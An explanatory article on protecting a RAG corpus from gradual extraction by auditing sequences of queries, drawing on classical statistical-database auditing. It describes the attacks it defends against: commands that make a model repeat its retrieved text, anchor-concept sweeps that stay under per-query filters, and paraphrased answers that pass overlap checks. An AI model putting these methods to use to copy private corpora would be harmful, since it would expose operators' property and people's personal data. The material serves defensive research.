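# Auditing the sequence of queries to protect a RAG corpus from gradual extraction

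## How a RAG corpus can be copied one ordinary question at a time

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a collection of documents, called a corpus. A search component finds relevant passages, and a large language model, a program that produces text, writes an answer from them. Companies use RAG for customer support, for staff assistants that draw on internal documents, and for some medical chatbots that draw on earlier patient records. Operators like it because they can change the documents without retraining the model. The corpus is often private, and users get answers without ever opening the files.

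Corpus extraction means copying a large part of a RAG system's documents, or of the knowledge in them, through its answers. Someone with an ordinary account can do this by asking question after question and saving the answers. Every question can be one a customer would ask, so a filter that judges one question at a time has little evidence of extraction. Computer scientists met a similar difficulty with statistical databases in the 1970s and responded by judging each query together with all the queries answered before it.

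### From a question to an answer

*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paid support assistant that draws on a software vendor's private issue tickets and internal notes on how staff resolved them. Suppose a customer asks why replication, the copying of data between servers, stops after the March update.

Before any question arrives, the operator cuts the documents into chunks, perhaps a paragraph or a ticket each, which the system stores and retrieves as units. An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts close in meaning get lists that point in similar directions. The chunks and their embeddings go into a vector store. *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a RAG system: the embedding model, the vector store, a similarity function and the language model.

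When the question comes in, the same embedding model converts it too, and the system scores it against the chunks. The usual score is cosine similarity. For a question q and a chunk d with embeddings E(q) and E(d), it is

sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖),

which is the product of the two lists, entry by entry and summed, divided by their lengths. A score of 1 means the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and a ticket about failed replication has (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A note about invoices at (1, 0) scores 0.60.

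The system keeps the k chunks with the highest scores. Many systems then add a reranker, a second model that scores the question and each candidate together. Reranking is slower but usually more accurate, so it runs only on this short list. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes one set-up that retrieved sixteen candidates and kept four. The chunks that are kept form the retrieved set, which for the replication question might be two old tickets, a release note and an engineer's memo. The system adds them to the model's input beside the question, and the model writes something like "Install hotfix 12, then reboot the replica."

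The customer sees that sentence but not the four chunks, their identifiers or their scores. The operator can log all of these for every question and every account. Any defence that works on the sequence of queries depends on this difference.

### Copying the words and gathering the knowledge

An extractor can be after two things, the first of which is the verbatim text of the chunks. The crude method is to instruct the model to repeat its input, and most early attacks were variations on this. Di Maio and colleagues' program wrote a natural-looking passage around topics it had already found in the corpus, then appended an overt command to output the retrieved text.

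The other target is the knowledge. Here the extractor asks what a customer would ask and collects the facts in the model's own wording. Yao and colleagues call the two kinds of attack explicit and implicit, and they measure the implicit kind by coverage, the share of the corpus that has appeared in at least one retrieved set. If D is the corpus and R(q) the retrieved set for question q, then after B questions

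coverage = |R(q₁) ∪ R(q₂) ∪ … ∪ R(q_B)| / |D|.

Coverage is closer to an upper limit on exposure than to a count of what leaked, because a model given four chunks may use only one. A copying score, by contrast, understates what leaked. *SNAPRAG* (2026) reports both measures for the attack by Yao and colleagues, which reaches much of a corpus but reproduces little of it verbatim. The paper concludes that a copying score cannot be the only measure of such an attack.

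How much harm verbatim copying or paraphrasing does depends on what the corpus contains. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly representative range of test data, including patients' questions to doctors, the internal email of the energy company Enron, the text of the Harry Potter books, and an encyclopedic collection about Pokémon. A loose summary does a novelist limited harm because most of the property is in the wording, but a diagnosis tied to a recognisable person is a disclosure even when paraphrased. The Datenschutzkonferenz (2025), the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, has issued guidance on RAG that partly covers reducing the risks to people whose data a system holds.

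Wang and colleagues cite estimates that three large knowledge collections cost millions of dollars to build: $120 million for Cyc, $5.1 million for DBpedia and $10 million for YAGO. A rival who gathers the facts through a chat window can connect them to another language model and sell a similar service. Paraphrases work nearly as well as the original text for this purpose.

European law has a rule for roughly this kind of gradual copying. The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996) gives the maker of a database a right in its contents, separate from copyright, if assembling them took substantial investment. It forbids the repeated and systematic extraction of even insubstantial parts when this conflicts with normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably harms the maker's interests. In *Directmedia v Albert-Ludwigs-Universität Freiburg* (2008), the European Court of Justice counted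 repeated or systematic small transfers as extraction if together they would rebuild a substantial part of the database. Both texts are older than RAG, and it is less clear how they apply to answers in a model's own words.

### Filters that judge one query at a time

Operators usually defend a RAG corpus with per-query filters, which judge each question or answer without regard to earlier ones. Wang and colleagues assembled a typical set. An intent classifier, itself a language model, decides from the question whether the user is trying to extract documents. A keyword list blocks suspicious terms. An instruction added to the model's input directs it to restrict its answer to the relevant part of the retrieved text and ignore orders to reveal the rest. The last filter checks the finished answer for overlap with the source.

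Implementations differ in how they handle a flagged query. The classifier that Qi and colleagues tested returns yes or no, and a "yes" stops the query before retrieval. *LeakDojo* (2026) uses three classes. The system lets safe questions through, and it strips the hostile instruction from unsafe ones and answers the remainder. For questions of unknown intent, it falls back on fixed rules that remove common phrases for overriding instructions.

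The overlap check can miss a leak because of how its score is calculated. Wang and colleagues and *LeakDojo* use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in two texts, with gaps allowed. In its balanced form, the score is twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the texts. Suppose the engineer's memo has nine words, "Restart the replica node after you install hotfix 12", and the assistant's answer has seven, "Install hotfix 12, then reboot the replica". The longest shared series is "install hotfix 12", so the score is 2 × 3 / (9 + 7) = 0.375, whereas an exact copy would score 1. The answer is below the threshold of 0.5 that Wang and colleagues used, so it passes the check even though it contains everything a repairer would want from the memo. Most real chunks are much longer, which lowers the score of a short answer further.

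An operator could make the filter stricter by lowering its threshold or by comparing meanings instead of words. But a filter strict enough to stop paraphrases would also block legitimate answers, because a good RAG answer is supposed to agree with its source in meaning.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, found the same gap with a different guard, which blanks out eight-word sequences that match the source. The guard stopped the copying of long passages, but a questioner who adapted to the replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts within three queries, up from 3.3% after the first. Such results may come as a surprise because few studies test for this kind of attack. Of the 118 studies of RAG defences that the team surveyed, 51 gave the simulated attacker a single query, and only 11 allowed several queries with a chance to adapt to the replies. Only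 16 modelled an authorised user, such as a subscriber who may ask questions but may not copy the database.

The filters still work well against overt commands, and an operator without them is open to the crudest attacks. But the intent classifier works only if bad intent is visible in the text of the query, an assumption Qi and colleagues state openly. When Yao and colleagues ran an intent detector on the questions from their own implicit attack, it flagged 1.07% of them.

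### What an anchor-concept sweep looks like from the operator's side

Wang and colleagues made the implicit attack systematic. The extractor picks an anchor concept, which is a keyword on the corpus's subject, and builds an ordinary-looking question around it. In an anchor-concept sweep, the extractor asks a series of these questions, moving from concept to concept to reach new parts of the corpus.

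The extractor starts the sweep with obvious concepts. For a product's support assistant, these might be replication, storage and login, and each yields a question that a real customer might send. The extractor then uses the replies to choose what to ask next. A reply of "I have no information on that" suggests that the concept lies outside the corpus, so the extractor drops it and closely related concepts. A full reply suggests that the corpus contains more nearby, so the extractor picks a concept related to that reply but not too close to the question just asked. Once the replies become repetitive, it moves to a different area. The program built by Yao and colleagues also keeps a map of everything learned so far and searches it for gaps, such as a fault whose cause is known but whose repair is not.

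Each entry in the operator's log is an ordinary support question. Differences between users appear only when you read each account's entries together. The table compares two invented users of an assistant that retrieves four chunks per question from a corpus of 1,000 numbered chunks.

| | Customer with one fault | Anchor-concept sweep |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 12, 87, 301, 640 | 12, 87, 301, 640 |
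| Second question | 12, 87, 301, 415 | 45, 210, 512, 733 |
| Third question | 12, 301, 415, 640 | 87, 150, 466, 902 |
| Different chunks retrieved so far | 5 | 11 |

The first row is the same for both users, so no filter could separate them at that point. By the third question, the customer has retrieved the same few chunks repeatedly, while the sweep has an overlap (chunks shared between two queries) of only one chunk. At four chunks per question, the sweep would need at least 250 questions to reach the whole corpus, which would leave a long record of queries. In practice it would need many more, because overlap grows as the unexplored part shrinks and some chunks rarely rank high for any natural question.

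### Query auditing and how to score a detector

Query auditing means deciding whether to answer a query by considering it together with all the queries already answered. The textbook case is a database that gives out totals but keeps individual records secret. A user asks for the combined salary of ten employees, then for the combined salary of nine of the same ten. Either total is harmless alone, but subtracting one from the other reveals the tenth salary. Researchers call it compromise when the answers determine an individual's value. A filter that checks each query separately would allow both requests, while an auditor that keeps the history would refuse the second. For some kinds of query, there are theorems on how many answers a database can give before compromise becomes possible. An auditor for RAG would presumably keep a history of retrieved sets, or of questions, and look for signs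 that someone is systematically working through the corpus.

Such an auditor will make mistakes, since busy customers also ask about many things. Researchers have standard measures for these mistakes. Suppose a detector gives every user a suspicion score. Four extractors score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and five ordinary users score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Flagging everyone above 0.6 catches two of the four extractors, a true positive rate of 50%, and wrongly flags one of the five ordinary users, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cuts the false positive rate to 0%, but the true positive rate falls to 25%.

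AUC, short for area under the curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen extractor scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary user, with ties counting half. In the example, the extractor scores higher in fourteen of the twenty possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1.

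A detector can have a good AUC and still raise too many false alarms for any operator to use. Suppose a service has 10,000 ordinary users and ten extractors. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 100 ordinary users, so even if it catches all ten extractors, 100 of its 110 flags are wrong. For this reason, Wang and colleagues report the true positive rate at false positive rates of 1% and 10% alongside the AUC.

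Queries that range widely across the corpus are one possible sign of extraction, and there may be others. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) covers a related attack, in which someone tries to establish whether a particular document is in the corpus. The sign of that attack would be repeated retrieval of the same document within a short time. The paper proposes limiting each document's exposure and monitoring whole sessions, but acknowledges that this would not be a complete solution. Legitimate users can produce both patterns. A customer with a stubborn fault also triggers repeated retrievals, and a consultant who looks after thirty clients may range as widely as an extractor.

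## What was proved about auditing queries to statistical databases

Census offices and hospitals wanted statistical databases that would give researchers counts and totals without disclosing any individual's record. By the 1970s, computer systems could already control who could read or change a file. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, argued that such controls do not solve the problem because they keep no history of the information already given out. In their model, a database is compromised once a user knows a value that the user must not learn.

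### Why a minimum group size fails

Many designers trusted a per-query filter that refused any query about fewer than k people. A minimum alone doesn't protect an individual, because someone can query all n people, then everyone except one, and subtract the answers to get that person's value. The rule therefore also needs a maximum, so the database answers only if the group has between k and n − k members.

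Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), showed that this rule almost always fails too. In their example, a college has twelve staff and k = 2, so the database answers questions about groups of two to ten people. A user knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and wants to learn her salary. She is the only person who fits that description, so the database refuses a direct question. But it reports that the five women earn $90,000 in total, and that the four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The user can check beforehand that the description fits only one person by subtracting the head counts, 5 − 4 = 1.

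The group of four women is an individual tracker, a device that Jan Schlörer of the University of Ulm had described earlier. It has to be built afresh for each target. Denning and her co-authors added the general tracker, which works for the whole database and requires no prior knowledge of anyone in it. A general tracker is any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members. In the college that means four to eight people, so the seven men will do. The user first finds the total for everyone by adding the men's salaries to the women's, $104,000 + $90,000 = $194,000. To get the total q(C) for a forbidden small group C, the user then pads C with each half of the staff in turn:

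q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone).

Together, the two padded groups count everyone once and the members of C a second time, so subtracting the grand total leaves the total for C. If C is Dodd alone, the padded groups have eight and five members, both well within the limits, and the sum is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. The same seven men would also work for any other forbidden group. A similar formula covers groups that are too large, and six queries are always enough.

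Raising k does not help much. A general tracker can exist only while k is at most a quarter of n, but Denning and colleagues found that a pair of nested groups can work in its place for k up to a third of n. With k = 4, the college database would answer only for groups of four to eight, but they still found that Dodd had given $50 in political contributions. Stricter limits leave an honest researcher very few queries to ask, and individual trackers usually still exist.

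Trackers are also common. The paper proves that a general tracker exists whenever n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. The varied records that make a database useful to researchers therefore also expose it to trackers. Schlörer had calculated that if all values within each category are equally likely, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, and a user could find one by guessing. That assumption is generous, and the paper acknowledges that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases. But Schlörer had examined a medical database in which ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knew ten such facts about a patient could find an individual tracker within 1,024 queries.

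### Limiting the overlap between queries

Dodd's salary came out so easily because the two groups of women had four members in common. An obvious remedy is to limit overlap. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton studied a database that adds up exactly k records per query and allows any two queries to share at most r of them. The user may know ℓ of the values in advance. They wrote S(n, k, r, ℓ) for the smallest number of queries that can compromise a database of n records, and proved that

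S(n, k, r, ℓ) ≥ 1 + (k − (ℓ + 1)) / r.

The proof counts the records that must appear in more than one query. To isolate one person's value, the user has to cancel out everyone else's, and an unknown value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. Of the k records in the first query, up to ℓ may already be known and one may be the target, so at least k − (ℓ + 1) must appear again in later queries. Each later query can repeat at most r records from the first, so the user needs at least (k − (ℓ + 1)) / r more queries.

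Suppose each query covers ten people, any two queries may share at most one person, and the user starts out knowing none of the salaries. Then k = 10, r = 1 and ℓ = 0, and the bound is 1 + 9/1 = 10, so any nine answers are safe. If the user already knows four of the salaries, the bound drops to 1 + 5/1 = 6. If the user knows none but two queries may share up to three people, it is 1 + 9/3 = 4.

The bound is a minimum, and the number of queries an attack needs is often higher. For an overlap of one, Dobkin and colleagues also constructed an attack that succeeds with 2k − 1 queries if the database has at least k² − k + 1 records. With groups of ten, that means nineteen queries and 91 records, so the fewest queries that can succeed against a database of that size is between ten and nineteen. They also proved that no attack of this kind can succeed if the database has fewer than 55 records, because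 there are too few people to form the required groups.

The bound permits few answers, and it does not depend on the size of the database, n. An operator who relied on it would have to stop after nine answers whether the database held a hundred records or ten million. The rule also treats every series of queries with the same overlap as equally dangerous, although many series of nineteen queries would reveal nothing.

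It is hard to tell by eye which queries would reveal an individual's data. In an example from Dobkin et al., a database publishes twelve totals for nine political donors, each covering three donors who share an industry, a party, a region or a degree of official favour. Together, the totals determine all nine donations, including one of $60,000. Medians can be just as revealing. If a database reports the median of any nine numbers the user picks, the user can learn one of the numbers exactly in at most seventeen queries.

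### Exact auditing of sums

Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, studied how a user can infer protected values from a sequence of queries. Their system for sums, Audit Expert, uses linear algebra to work out exactly what the answers so far reveal, and refuses a query only if the new answer would let the user deduce someone's value. Suppose four employees, a, b, c and d, earn 40, 55, 60 and 70 thousand dollars. Audit Expert writes each query as a row of four numbers, with a 1 for every employee in the sum and a 0 for the rest.

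| Query, in order | Row (a, b, c, d) | True answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + c | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 155 | Answer |
| c + d | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 130 | Answer |
| a + b + d | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 165 | Refuse |
| a + d | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 110 | Answer |

A user can multiply the answers by any numbers and add or subtract the results. Doing the same to the rows produces new rows, and all the rows obtainable this way form the row space. Employee c's salary corresponds to the row (0, 0, 1, 0), which is c's unit vector. If that vector is in the row space, the user can calculate c's salary. The user cannot calculate anyone's salary from the sums alone if the row space contains no unit vector.

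The third query in the table fails this test. Adding the first two rows and subtracting the third gives (0, 0, 2, 0), and doing the same with the answers gives 155 + 130 − 165 = 120, so c earns 60. No two of these queries would have revealed a salary, so an auditor that compared each new query with the earlier ones, one pair at a time, would have allowed the third.

The auditor does not have to search the whole row space. It can keep the rows in reduced form, the tidy form that results when one solves simultaneous equations by elimination. A unit vector is in the row space exactly when one of the reduced rows has a single nonzero entry. After the first two queries the reduced rows are (1, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the first of these from the third query's row, (1, 1, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0, 0, 2), which has one nonzero entry, so the auditor refuses. (That entry belongs to d, because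 the third answer would have exposed both c and d.)

After the fourth query the auditor has answered three independent sums, none of which can be calculated from the others. It cannot answer another independent sum, because four would let the user solve for all four salaries. In general, an exact auditor can answer at most n − 1 independent sums about n people. Repeated questions don't count towards this limit because they add no new row. The limit grows with the database, unlike the limit of nine answers under the overlap rule. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) analysed how useful such an auditor remains to honest users, and found that on large databases it can answer sum queries with few refusals.

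The method also takes a lot of time and storage on large databases. The reduced rows may fill a table of nearly n by n numbers, and checking a new query can take on the order of n² steps. For 10,000 employees, the table could have about 100 million entries. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* reports that Audit Expert, used as its inventors intended, seemed suitable only for small databases. The paper recommends a static mode, which needs much less time and storage because the operator decides in advance which queries can be answered.

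Auditing becomes harder when the data changes. If b gets a raise, b's new salary is a fifth unknown, and the old one still needs protection because earlier answers depend on it. The list of unknowns grows with every change. Shieh and Lin (1999), in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases*, note that Chin's audit scheme prohibits updates because its time and storage requirements would otherwise grow without limit.

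### Yes-or-no data

The row test assumes that a salary could be any number. When a user knows that only certain values are possible, the answers can reveal more than the row space contains. For example, a database might record whether each of five patients has an infection, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One query shows that exactly three of patients A, B, D and E are infected, and another shows that exactly one of C, D and E is. Neither answer alone determines any patient's status, but subtracting the second from the first gives A + B − C = 2, which is possible only if A and B are infected and C is not. The row space contains no unit vector, so Audit Expert would have answered both queries.

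An auditor for such data has to check whether any patient has the same value in every assignment of zeros and ones that fits the answers. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2003), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, proved that this problem is coNP-complete when users may ask for the sum over any group. A fast general method for solving it would therefore imply P = NP, and nobody has found one. Five patients have only 32 possible assignments, but fifty have about a quadrillion, although a good algorithm would not need to try them all.

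How hard auditing is depends on which queries the database allows. If the records are ordered by one attribute, such as age, and every query covers consecutive records, an auditor can check the query history quickly. With two orderings, such as age and income, and queries that cover rectangles, the problem is hard again. Kleinberg and his co-authors designed a fast approximate auditor that prevents every compromise but also refuses some harmless queries. An operator who wants fast auditing therefore has to restrict the permitted queries or refuse some harmless ones.

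### Refusals that reveal the answer

*Simulatable Auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that refusing a query can reveal information about the secret data. For years, most designs had relied on the assumption that it doesn't. An auditor with a finished log of queries and answers can check whether a compromise has already happened. An obvious way to apply this check to live queries is to calculate the true answer to each new query, run the check as if the database had given that answer, and refuse if the check finds a compromise. But the decision to refuse then depends on the secret data, so it carries information about that data.

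Suppose a user asks for the largest of three values and the database replies that max(a, b, c) = 9. The user then asks for max(a, b). If the true answer is also 9, answering is harmless, because either a or b might be the 9. If it is lower, c must be 9, so the auditor refuses. But a user who knows how the auditor works can conclude from the refusal that c = 9, so the refusal discloses the value it was meant to protect.

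An attacker can repeat this across the whole database. The attacker divides the records into groups of four, all with different values, and asks for the largest value in each group, then leaves out one member at random and asks again. In a quarter of the groups, the omitted record holds the largest value, so the auditor refuses and the attacker learns that record. In the other groups, the attacker leaves out another of the remaining members and learns the largest value in a further quarter of the original groups. The attacker now knows one value from half the groups, which is an eighth of all the records. On a database of 8,000 records, the attacker would expect to learn about 1,000 values.

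On yes-or-no data, coded as 1 or 0, the leak can be nearly complete. The attacker asks for the sum of patients 1 and 2, then of patients 2 and 3, and so on. The auditor answers when the sum is 1, because that reveals neither patient's value, and refuses when it is 0 or 2, because either would reveal both. The attacker can therefore infer from an answer that the two values differ and from a refusal that they match. By the end of the list, only two databases are possible, one with every value the opposite of the other, and the attacker can identify the right one from a single known record, perhaps their own. *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* (Kenthapadi, 2006) reports more generally that an attacker could use some of the previously proposed auditors to compromise a large fraction of the individuals in the data.

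### Simulatable auditing and what it costs

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim fixed the leak by restricting what the auditor may use. A simulatable auditor uses only the new query and the past queries and answers to decide whether to respond. It must not use the true answer to the new query or any other data the user has not seen. The user could run the same program and predict every refusal, so refusals reveal nothing new about the data.

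Audit Expert already satisfies this condition. Its test uses only which rows each query covers, not the salaries, so anyone who knows the past queries can repeat it. The auditor for maximums needs a new rule. Before it answers max(a, b), it must check every answer consistent with max(a, b, c) = 9 and refuse if any would expose a value. An answer of 7 would reveal that c is 9, so the auditor refuses whatever the data are. Although infinitely many answers are possible, it needs to test only the past answers to overlapping queries, a point between each neighbouring pair of them, and a point beyond each end.

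The simulatable auditor also refuses queries whose true answers would be harmless. If a, b and c are equally likely to be the largest, the true answer to max(a, b) is a harmless 9 in two cases out of three, but the auditor refuses in those cases too. With yes-or-no data, an auditor that must refuse whenever some possible answer would expose somebody has to refuse every sum, including the first, because any sum might turn out to be 0, which would reveal that everyone in the group has the value 0.

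Part of the trouble is that the definition of compromise counts only exact knowledge. This is too strict here, because an improbable answer can block a useful query. In other cases it is too lax, because an auditor that prevents a user from learning that a salary is exactly $60,000 may still let the user learn that it lies between $59,990 and $60,010. Kenthapadi and his co-authors therefore proposed a probabilistic definition. Before any query, a user might think there is a 20% chance that a certain salary lies between $50,000 and $60,000. The auditor limits the factor by which answers may change such probabilities. A limit of 1.25, for instance, would keep this one between 16% and 25%. The auditor refuses a query if the answer would be too likely to push some probability outside its limits.

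Under this definition, they could audit sums without leaking information through refusals. But the auditor has to assume a probability distribution for the data, and the guarantee is only as good as that assumption. It also has to estimate how each of many possible answers would change the probabilities, which takes a lot of computation. Nabar and colleagues built efficient auditors for maximums, and for mixtures of maximums and minimums, under both the exact and the probabilistic definition. Arbitrary queries remained difficult to audit. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* (2009) described existing methods as needing a lot of time and storage, especially when the aim is to keep users from narrowing a value down to an interval. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposed a mechanism that covers sums, maximums, minimums and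 deviations together and does not leak information through refusals. Some designs let refusals depend on the data in a controlled way, which restores some of the lost usefulness.

### Colluding users and deliberate refusals

All of these auditors require a choice of whose history to examine. If the database keeps a separate history for each account, two users can split an attack. In the example with four salaries, one user asks for a + b + c and a colleague asks for a + b + c + d. Neither history contains a unit vector, but if the two share their answers, they can subtract one from the other and learn d's salary. One person with two accounts can do the same.

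The standard defence against collusion is to treat all users as one and keep a single history of their queries. This stops collusion among account holders completely, because the auditor already guards against a single user who has all the answers, and a group cannot work out anything that user could not. But all users then share one limit. A database of 1,000 records can answer at most 999 independent sums, or about twenty for each of fifty researchers, and those who arrive late may get nothing new. Most of the fifty have probably never spoken to one another, so many of the refusals guard against collusion that is not happening.

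A shared history does not include what users learn elsewhere. An employee knows her own salary and may know a colleague's from a job advertisement. An auditor can add such values to the history as if it had already disclosed them, but the operator has to guess which values users know. The overlap bound accounts for prior knowledge in a similar way, through ℓ.

The other standing objection is that a hostile user can provoke refusals on purpose. Suppose he asks the first question of a new database, and it is for a + b + c. The auditor answers, and from then on it has to refuse the total for all four employees, because subtraction would expose d. Most honest users presumably want the total payroll, and if the auditor keeps a shared history, none of them can get it. Simulatable auditing makes the sabotage easier to plan, since the attacker can calculate in advance which questions each of his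 own will block.

Operators can address this by reserving important queries before the database opens, entering the payroll total and other essential figures in the history as if somebody had already asked for them. The auditor then refuses a + b + c and keeps the total available. This works for figures that the operator can foresee, such as those a statistical office publishes every year. It does little for a researcher with a new question, and every independent sum on the reserved list uses up one of the n − 1 places.

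### From refusing queries to adding noise

Auditing keeps the answers exact but limits which ones a user can have. The alternative is to answer more freely but slightly inaccurately. In 1980 Denning proposed calculating each frequency or average from a random sample of the group, so that a user cannot control exactly whose records go into an answer. A user attempting a tracker attack then has to subtract two estimates, each with its own sampling error, and for large groups those errors are much larger than one person's value. The averages themselves become relatively more accurate as the group grows. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, an overview by Denning and Schlorer, also lists added noise among the ways to protect individuals.

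Nobody knew how much noise was enough until Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved that small errors offer little protection. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) states the result simply. Each of n people has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the attacker knows enough about everyone to tell the records apart. A query selects a group by known characteristics and counts the members whose bit is 1. The database's answer may differ from the true count by at most αn, where α is the permitted error as a fraction of the database's size.

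In the simplest attack, the attacker asks about every possible group and then looks for any list of n bits that fits all the answers to within αn. At least one such list exists, because the true one fits. Every list that fits is wrong about at most 4αn people. If a list were wrong about more than 4αn, it would have either more than 2αn zeros that should be ones or more than 2αn ones that should be zeros. For the group made up of just those people, the true count and the list's count would differ by more than 2αn, so no single answer could be within αn of both. The attacker asked about that group too, and the answer is within αn of the true count, so the list doesn't fit.

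With 100 people and errors of up to 5 either way, α is 0.05, and the attacker gets at least 80 of the 100 secrets right. The attack is impractical because there are 2¹⁰⁰ groups, or about 10³⁰, and no one could ask that many questions. Still, the result shows that an error of 5% provides no lasting protection against unlimited queries.

Dinur and Nissim's other attack is practical because it uses linear programming, which is efficient, instead of searching through every list of bits. The attacker asks about random groups, with the number of groups roughly proportional to n. The attacker then finds numbers between 0 and 1 that fit the answers and rounds each to 0 or 1. If every answer is within E of the truth, the reconstruction is wrong about at most some constant times E² people, with high probability. For 10,000 people and errors of up to 10, E² is 100, or 1% of the database before multiplying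 by the constant. The attack works as long as E is well below the square root of n, which is 100 in this example.

A database can be reconstructed even if a few answers are very noisy. Cohen and colleagues report that an efficient reconstruction is possible if at least 75% of the answers are accurate, and that an inefficient one needs only 51%. The queries don't have to be perfectly random. Many natural families of queries also allow reconstruction, including counts of people who share a few characteristics, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. For simpler families, such as histograms, less noise is enough to protect people.

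Errors above the square root of n stop this attack, but they do not guarantee privacy. Cohen and his co-authors describe a database that picks half of its records at random and answers every query from that half, scaled up. Nobody can reliably reconstruct 75% of the secrets, because the unused half never affects an answer, but enough queries can expose everyone in the chosen half. Researchers therefore wanted a definition of privacy that would hold against any attack. The reconstruction results led directly to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the probabilities of the outputs.

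Much of the field followed this route because it avoids several difficulties of auditing. The noise does not depend on a correct guess about what users already know. The system does not have to run a coNP-complete check before each answer, and a well-designed system does not leak information through its refusals. Total disclosure still grows with the number of answers, so the operator has to keep count of them. The loss of accuracy is often tolerable for statistics, particularly in large databases. An error of 100 is 1% of a population of 10,000, and an error of 1,000 is 0.1% of a population of a million.

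## Which parts of query auditing carry over to RAG and which do not

A small random error does little harm to a population total but can ruin a repair instruction. Auditing keeps answers exact, so it seems better suited than noise to a RAG corpus. However, the theorems about auditing cover sums, maximums and similar queries, not retrieved text, so applying them to RAG is an argument by analogy. The mapping, the invented twelve-chunk corpus and the conclusions drawn from it are part of that argument. Published findings appear under their authors' names or paper titles.

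### Matching the parts

| Statistical database | RAG system | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Record, such as one salary | Chunk | Two chunks can state the same fact |
| Query set, the records a query covers | Retrieved set | The user specifies the first, but the search component picks the second |
| Numerical answer | Generated text | A text may disclose all of a chunk or hardly any of it |
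| Compromise of one individual's value | Coverage above a limit | Algebra settles the first, but the operator has to choose the second |

The last row has to replace a fact about one record with a fact about the whole collection, because the operator's service is to show users the content of individual chunks. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026), which plants marker tokens in documents to detect leaks, also aims to prevent large-scale reconstruction of the collection and does not promise to protect any individual fact. A coverage limit therefore does not protect a patient whose diagnosis is in one chunk. That patient needs access controls or some other protection.

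Database researchers have studied a problem closer to this one than the salary totals. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, observed that releasing a limited part of an information resource often poses no risk, but releasing enough of it might. The standard example is the phone book of a secret government agency. Callers can ask for any one entry, but the book as a whole is classified.

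*Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, by Marks, Motro and Jajodia, describes an auditor for such a book. For each protected set, it stores the total number of entries (N), the maximum a user may have (T), and the number the user already has (D). Only entries new to the user count, and the auditor refuses a query if D plus the number of new entries would exceed T. Suppose T is 4 and a user already has three entries. A query that returns two of those and one new entry is allowed, since 3 + 1 = 4, but a query that returns two new entries is refused. An auditor for RAG can work in almost the same way.

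### Coverage and the exposure ledger

An auditor can calculate each user's coverage by dividing the number of different chunks retrieved for that user by N, the number of chunks in the corpus. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, use the same measure to check how much of a corpus a set of test questions covers. They can calculate it from the retrieval log alone, without judging any answer.

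The auditor keeps an exposure ledger, a running record of which chunks the system has retrieved, for whom and how often. When a question arrives, the system retrieves k chunks, and the auditor counts those not yet listed for this account. If the new total stays within the limit, the model answers and the auditor adds the new entries to the ledger. Otherwise the auditor refuses or takes some milder step. Only chunks that reach the language model count, so if the system finds sixteen candidates and passes four to the model, the auditor records four.

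Wang, Agrawal and El Abbadi built such a ledger for online shops in *HengHa*, long before RAG. They gave each visit a row of bits, one for each distinct combination of product attributes in the catalogue, and switched a bit on when a search returned a matching product.

Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *The future of statistical disclosure control*, name two main problems with refusing queries: the computing needed to track past queries, and collusion between users. Collusion remains a problem in RAG, but the computing problem nearly disappears. A ledger for a million chunks takes a million bits (125 kilobytes) per account, or 1.25 gigabytes for 10,000 accounts. Each new question requires only k lookups, whereas an exact auditor of sums may need on the order of n² steps.

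Each question adds at most k chunks to the ledger, so reaching a share c of a corpus of N chunks takes at least cN/k questions. For a corpus of 100,000 chunks, with at most four added per question, reaching a 10% limit takes at least 2,500 questions. This bound grows with the corpus, unlike the classical bound on overlapping sums.

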